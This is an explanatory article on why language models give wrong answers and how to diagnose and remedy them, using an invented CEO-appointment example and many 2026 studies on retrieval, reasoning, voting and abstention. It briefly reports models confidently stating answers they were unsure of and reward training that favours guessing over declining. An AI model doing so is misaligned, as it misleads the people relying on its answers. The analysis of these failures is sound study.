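OpenAI's explanation for o3, that it makes "more claims", can mean that the model states more facts in each answer. Errors add up over these facts as they do over the steps of a long task, so a longer answer is more likely to mislead someone even if the model is no less accurate about any single fact. Counting errors per claim removes this effect. GPT-5's thinking model made fewer errors per claim than o3, so its improvement can't come only from making fewer claims.

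In tests with short answers, a model makes more claims mostly by declining less often. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers can encourage this, just as benchmark scores do. Kalai and colleagues show the effect of guessing by comparing o4-mini with the newer GPT-5 thinking mini. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 51 more of every 100 questions, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. Both models reason, so the large difference in errors came from how readily they answered.

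This pattern persists. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers, for about the same net score. The company also found what it calls "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer that it was unsure of. Neither finding shows that reasoning training was responsible. Yu and colleagues consider the evidence that rewards favour answering stronger than the evidence that errors accumulate in long traces, but they still want a direct experiment. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same data with different rewards, repeat the training several times, and count correct answers, errors and unnecessary refusals.

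Whether errors accumulate in a long trace depends on how often the model corrects them. Suppose each stretch of text has a 2 percent chance of introducing an error into an error-free trace. Without corrections, 64 percent of traces would contain an error after 50 stretches. If each stretch also has an 18 percent chance of repairing an existing error, the share of faulty traces levels off at 10 percent, no matter how long the traces get. Real errors are less regular, but the example shows how hallucination could stay flat with a larger reasoning budget, as it did for GPT-5.5.

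Some models repeat a faulty line of reasoning instead of correcting it. Yao and colleagues found this in about 6 percent of the wrong answers from GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had the full training recipe, and in 15 to 18 percent of those from DeepMath-Zero. DeepMath-Zero also gave a final answer that contradicted its trace in more than 4 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 1 percent for GLM-4-Z1-32B. Even a model that checks its work carefully needs something to check it against. If it has misread a picture, it has to look at the picture again, and if it never stored a fact, it can't confirm a guess by thinking longer.

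## Choosing a remedy once the cause is known

Anyone who wants to fix a recurring error has to find its cause first, because the remedies aren't interchangeable. For example, a calculator can correct a bad subtraction, but correcting a wrong date takes a search.

### One wrong answer with four possible causes

The following example is invented. A company started in 2001. Its former chief executive took over in 2022 and its current one in 2025. Someone asks a model without search how many years passed between the company's founding and the current chief executive's appointment. The right answer is 24, but the model says 21. It could have reached that number in four ways:

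- Old fact. The training data ended before the 2025 appointment, so the model treats the former chief executive as the current one and subtracts 2001 from 2022.
- Recall failure. The model has stored the 2025 appointment, but the question brings out the 2022 one.
- Misused fact. The model gives 2025 when asked for the appointment year alone, but works with 2022 in the longer question.
- Invalid step. The model uses 2025 and 2001 and gets the subtraction wrong.

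A tester can run the checks in this order:

1. Ask the original question ten times, each time in a new conversation. If the model says 24 in nine of them, the 21 was an occasional slip.
2. Look up both years in a current source and compare the date of the 2025 appointment with the model's knowledge cutoff.
3. Ask for each year alone. Reword the question about the appointment some ten times, without mentioning 2025 or a change of leadership.
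4. Supply both years and ask the original question again, several times.
5. Read the reasoning trace, if there is one, and find the first wrong step.

| Cause | Appointment year when asked alone | Answer with both years supplied | First error in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old fact | 2022 in every wording | 24 | Uses 2022 |
| Recall failure | 2025 in some wordings, 2022 in others | 24 | Uses 2022 |
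| Misused fact | 2025 in every wording | 24 | Uses 2022 |
| Invalid step | 2025 in every wording | 21 | 2025 − 2001 = 21 |

If the model's training cutoff is later than the appointment and no wording of the question produces the answer 2025, the fact may be missing from the model, or present but not retrievable. The tester doesn't need to find out which, because the remedy in both cases is to supply the fact.

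Kim and colleagues advise trying other wordings before adding outside knowledge. This suits a company that will ask thousands of similar questions, but someone with a single question will finish sooner by looking up the date.

### Two causes at once

Suppose the model had instead said 22, because it used the old year, 2022, and counted both the first and the last year. When the tester supplies 2025, the answer changes to 25, which is still wrong. The change shows that the outdated year was one problem, and the remaining error shows that the counting is another, so this model needs both a current source and a calculator. A tester who recorded only "wrong" both times would miss the first cause.

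Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, measured how often models fail even when they have the right facts. Their benchmark, TRACK, has 1,500 questions on recent facts, programming and mathematics. The researchers first asked each model about each needed fact separately, then gave it the full question along with the facts it lacked. On the programming problems, the reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini included every needed fact in 77 percent of attempts, but almost half of those attempts still failed, leaving 41 percent of all attempts with both the right facts and a working program.

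### Retrieval for missing and changed facts

On TRACK's questions about recent facts, giving models the facts they lacked raised accuracy from 17 to 91 percent for Qwen-3 1.7B and from 50 to 94 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 33 to 34 percent for an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Further training on the new facts left Qwen-3 1.7B at 17 percent.

These are best-case results for retrieval, because each model received exactly the facts it lacked. When the researchers pooled the missing facts from 500 questions, Qwen-3 1.7B gave both a correct answer and correct facts in its reasoning in only 22 percent of responses, down from 84 percent. GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 71 percent. Besides taking more time and computing, fetching more documents can therefore make responses less accurate, at least for small models, because the useful fact becomes harder to pick out.

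Retrieval can also fail because the model relies on its stored knowledge instead of the retrieved text. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments in which supplied text changed models' answers less readily for facts that change often than for facts that never change. Facts that change often are the ones that most need retrieval. In the invented example, the model might receive the 2025 announcement and still use 2022.

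The retrieved texts may also disagree. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 5,781 examples with conflicting texts and found a consistent bias towards whichever evidence came first. If a 2023 profile of the company comes before the 2025 announcement, the model may answer 21 again. Removing outdated pages avoids the conflict. If that isn't possible, the user can swap the order of the pages and see whether the answer changes.

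### Rewording and thinking for recall failures

Rewording a question takes only a few extra calls to the model, but if nine wordings give 2022 and one gives 2025, a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which is right. The disagreement is mainly a reason to look the date up. Rewording is more useful to a developer who knows the answers to a set of test questions, finds a wording that works, and uses it for similar questions later.

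Switching on a model's reasoning mode can help even if the user doesn't know the answer. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, it recovered roughly half of the stored facts that models otherwise missed, with the clearest gains on obscure facts and reverse questions. Gekhman and colleagues found that less capable models gained more. Telling a reasoning model to think helps much less. When Ma and Hewitt added "think step-by-step" to the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B's scores on two sets of trivia questions rose by only 1.1 and 1.3 points.

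A more specific request may help more, such as asking the model to list the company's chief executives and their dates in office before it answers. The list uses extra tokens, and an invented entry can lead to a wrong answer.

Longer thinking can also undo the benefit of retrieval. With the missing facts in the prompt, Qwen-3 1.7B answered 91 percent of TRACK's questions about recent facts correctly, but only 51 percent when it thought for longer. The larger Qwen-3 8B did not have this problem, so anyone combining retrieval with longer thinking in a small model should test the combination first.

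### Stating the decisive constraint first

When a model knows a fact but doesn't use it, the obvious remedy is to have it write the fact down before answering. Hu and colleagues proposed this in their work on TrapQA but did not test it. The best-known evidence comes from the car-wash question.

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the question 20 times under each of several prompts. It never recommended driving when given no added instructions or only the role of an expert adviser. Adding a framework that required it to state the situation, task, action and result in order led it to recommend driving 17 times out of 20. Telling the adviser where the car was, without the framework, led it to do so only 6 times.

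The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures. The framework therefore worked when it led the model to write down the decisive constraint. Otherwise, the model only argued for the wrong answer in a more orderly way. The median response time rose from 4.6 to 7.9 seconds, though the adviser role alone accounted for most of the increase.

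The remedy worked much less often inside long prompts. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the framework succeeded in all 100 attempts when it was the only instruction. Inside two long prompts of the kind that commercial products use, it succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

Neither study included a version of the question without the constraint. Li and colleagues used their paired questions to test three general instructions on four models, including an instruction to list the conditions that the goal requires. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and model clearly improved a model's ability to tell the two versions apart, by 4 points. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, made DeepSeek R1 apply absent constraints 31 points more often.

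Stating the constraint itself worked better for models that tended to miss it. Adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12, compared with adding an irrelevant clause. Most of the stronger models gained little because they rarely missed the constraint anyway. A user who knows the decisive fact should therefore put it in the question. In the invented example, the user could ask the model to name the current chief executive and the year of appointment before it subtracts.

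### Calculators, code and proof checkers

An invalid step can be fixed with a tool that carries out or checks the step by fixed rules. A calculator returns 24 for 2025 − 2001 every time and uses almost no compute. But if the model enters 2022 instead of 2025, the calculator will return 21 just as reliably, so it doesn't help with the other three causes.

Running code extends this to longer procedures, such as the Tower of Hanoi. The program may be wrong, as o4-mini's results on TRACK show, so someone has to run it on cases with known answers. Yu and colleagues warn that passing such tests is only conditional evidence. EvalPlus, a stricter set of tests, rejects programs that weaker tests accept. Writing good tests takes skill, and tests don't cover requirements that their writers didn't think of.

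Proof checkers such as Lean examine every step, but the problem must first be translated into formal language. Yu and colleagues note that a model doing the translation may correct a faulty statement without flagging the change, so that the proof is valid but answers a different question. The translation is also laborious, and few everyday arguments have premises precise enough to formalize.

### Why repeated answers can agree on an error

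Self-consistency, a popular remedy for errors of any kind, means asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. It works well on occasional slips. If each independent attempt has a 70 percent chance of being right, the majority of 11 attempts will be right about 92 percent of the time. But if each attempt has only a 30 percent chance and the wrong ones all give the same answer, the majority will be right about 8 percent of the time. Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. A model with no information about the 2025 appointment will answer 21 in every attempt, so voting won't correct the error.

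When strong models make errors, they often repeat them across equivalent versions of a question. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, each asked in several equivalent versions. The models answered about nine in ten correctly. According to *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), which summarises the results, 60 percent of the errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8, where 1 means the same answer to every version. In most of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

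Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, with eight attempts at each of 1,171 problems. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one mathematics test, the probability of a match rose from 38 to 51 percent.

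Reasoning also cut the share of problems that the models got wrong more than half the time from 37 to 14 percent, so it can still be worth using. Voting captured about the same fraction of the remaining possible improvement on that mathematics test with or without reasoning, but with reasoning, the level of agreement between answers became a less reliable warning of errors. Weighting the votes by signs of confidence did not reliably beat a plain majority in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test.

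Asking several models the same question is a limited remedy, because they often share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote scored only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

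*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how little correlated voters add:

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here n is the number of voters, γ is the correlation between their votes, and n<sub>eff</sub> is the number of independent voters whose vote shares would vary as much as theirs. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

### Checking against outside evidence

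An outside source can expose an error that the model repeats in every attempt, because the source did not come from the model. In the invented example, one company announcement from 2025 outweighs any number of answers of 21. In TrapQA, a detector that compared answers with the scientists' profiles separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, while detectors based on disagreement did little better than chance.

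The evidence used to check an answer has to be independent of whatever produced the answer. *FinVeriQA* (2026) tested this by putting wrong figures into the passages that a financial question-answering system retrieved. When all the evidence contained wrong figures, every unchecked answer was wrong and unflagged. Checking answers against the same passages still left 65 percent wrong and unflagged, because those passages contained the wrong figures. Checking against independent sources reduced this to 23 percent.

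That check was good at catching bad evidence but not the system's other mistakes. When no figures were altered, half of the answers were unflagged errors under all three arrangements. Independent sources also take more work to find and compare, and two websites that copied the same press release count as one source. Yu and colleagues suggest a quick first screen that sends only doubtful claims to a slower check, but a confident error may pass it.

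When another model checks the answer, its own stored knowledge can interfere. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines models that grade answers against a supplied reference that conflicts with their stored knowledge. A checker whose stored knowledge also names the former chief executive might reject the correct answer, 24, even when given the announcement. A simple program or a person can compare dates or numbers instead.

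A check can also replace right answers with wrong ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting the answers a method corrects separately from those it spoils. A method that corrects ten answers and spoils eight has the same net gain as one that corrects two and spoils none, but its changes are much less trustworthy.

### When a model should decline

If no source can supply the missing fact and no tool can check the reasoning step, the remaining remedy is for the model to abstain from answering. This makes most sense where an error would do far more harm than a delay, as with a drug dose or an irreversible payment.

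Yu and colleagues use two measures to judge a system that can decline to answer. Coverage is the share of requests that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose one system answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 18 wrong, for a selective risk of 20 percent. A more cautious system answers 60 and gets 3 wrong, for a selective risk of 5 percent. The second system makes 15 fewer errors, but it also gives 15 fewer correct answers and leaves a person with 30 more questions to handle. It is the better choice only if avoiding those errors is worth more than the lost answers and the added work.

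Developers can train a model to abstain by using example replies that admit ignorance, or by using reinforcement learning that penalises wrong guesses more than admissions of ignorance. To choose the examples, they can ask the model each question several times and teach it to decline those it keeps getting wrong. However, the model may have stored some of those answers and failed to recall them, so it may learn to decline questions that it could have answered with different wording or more thinking.

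A model can decline to answer more often and give only slightly fewer correct answers. Comparing GPT-5 thinking mini with o4-mini on SimpleQA suggests this, though the two models also differ in other ways.

A model can often still give a partly useful answer by stating what the answer depends on. Without search, the model in the invented example could reply that the gap is 21 years if the chief executive appointed in 2022 is still in office. The user then knows which fact to look up.
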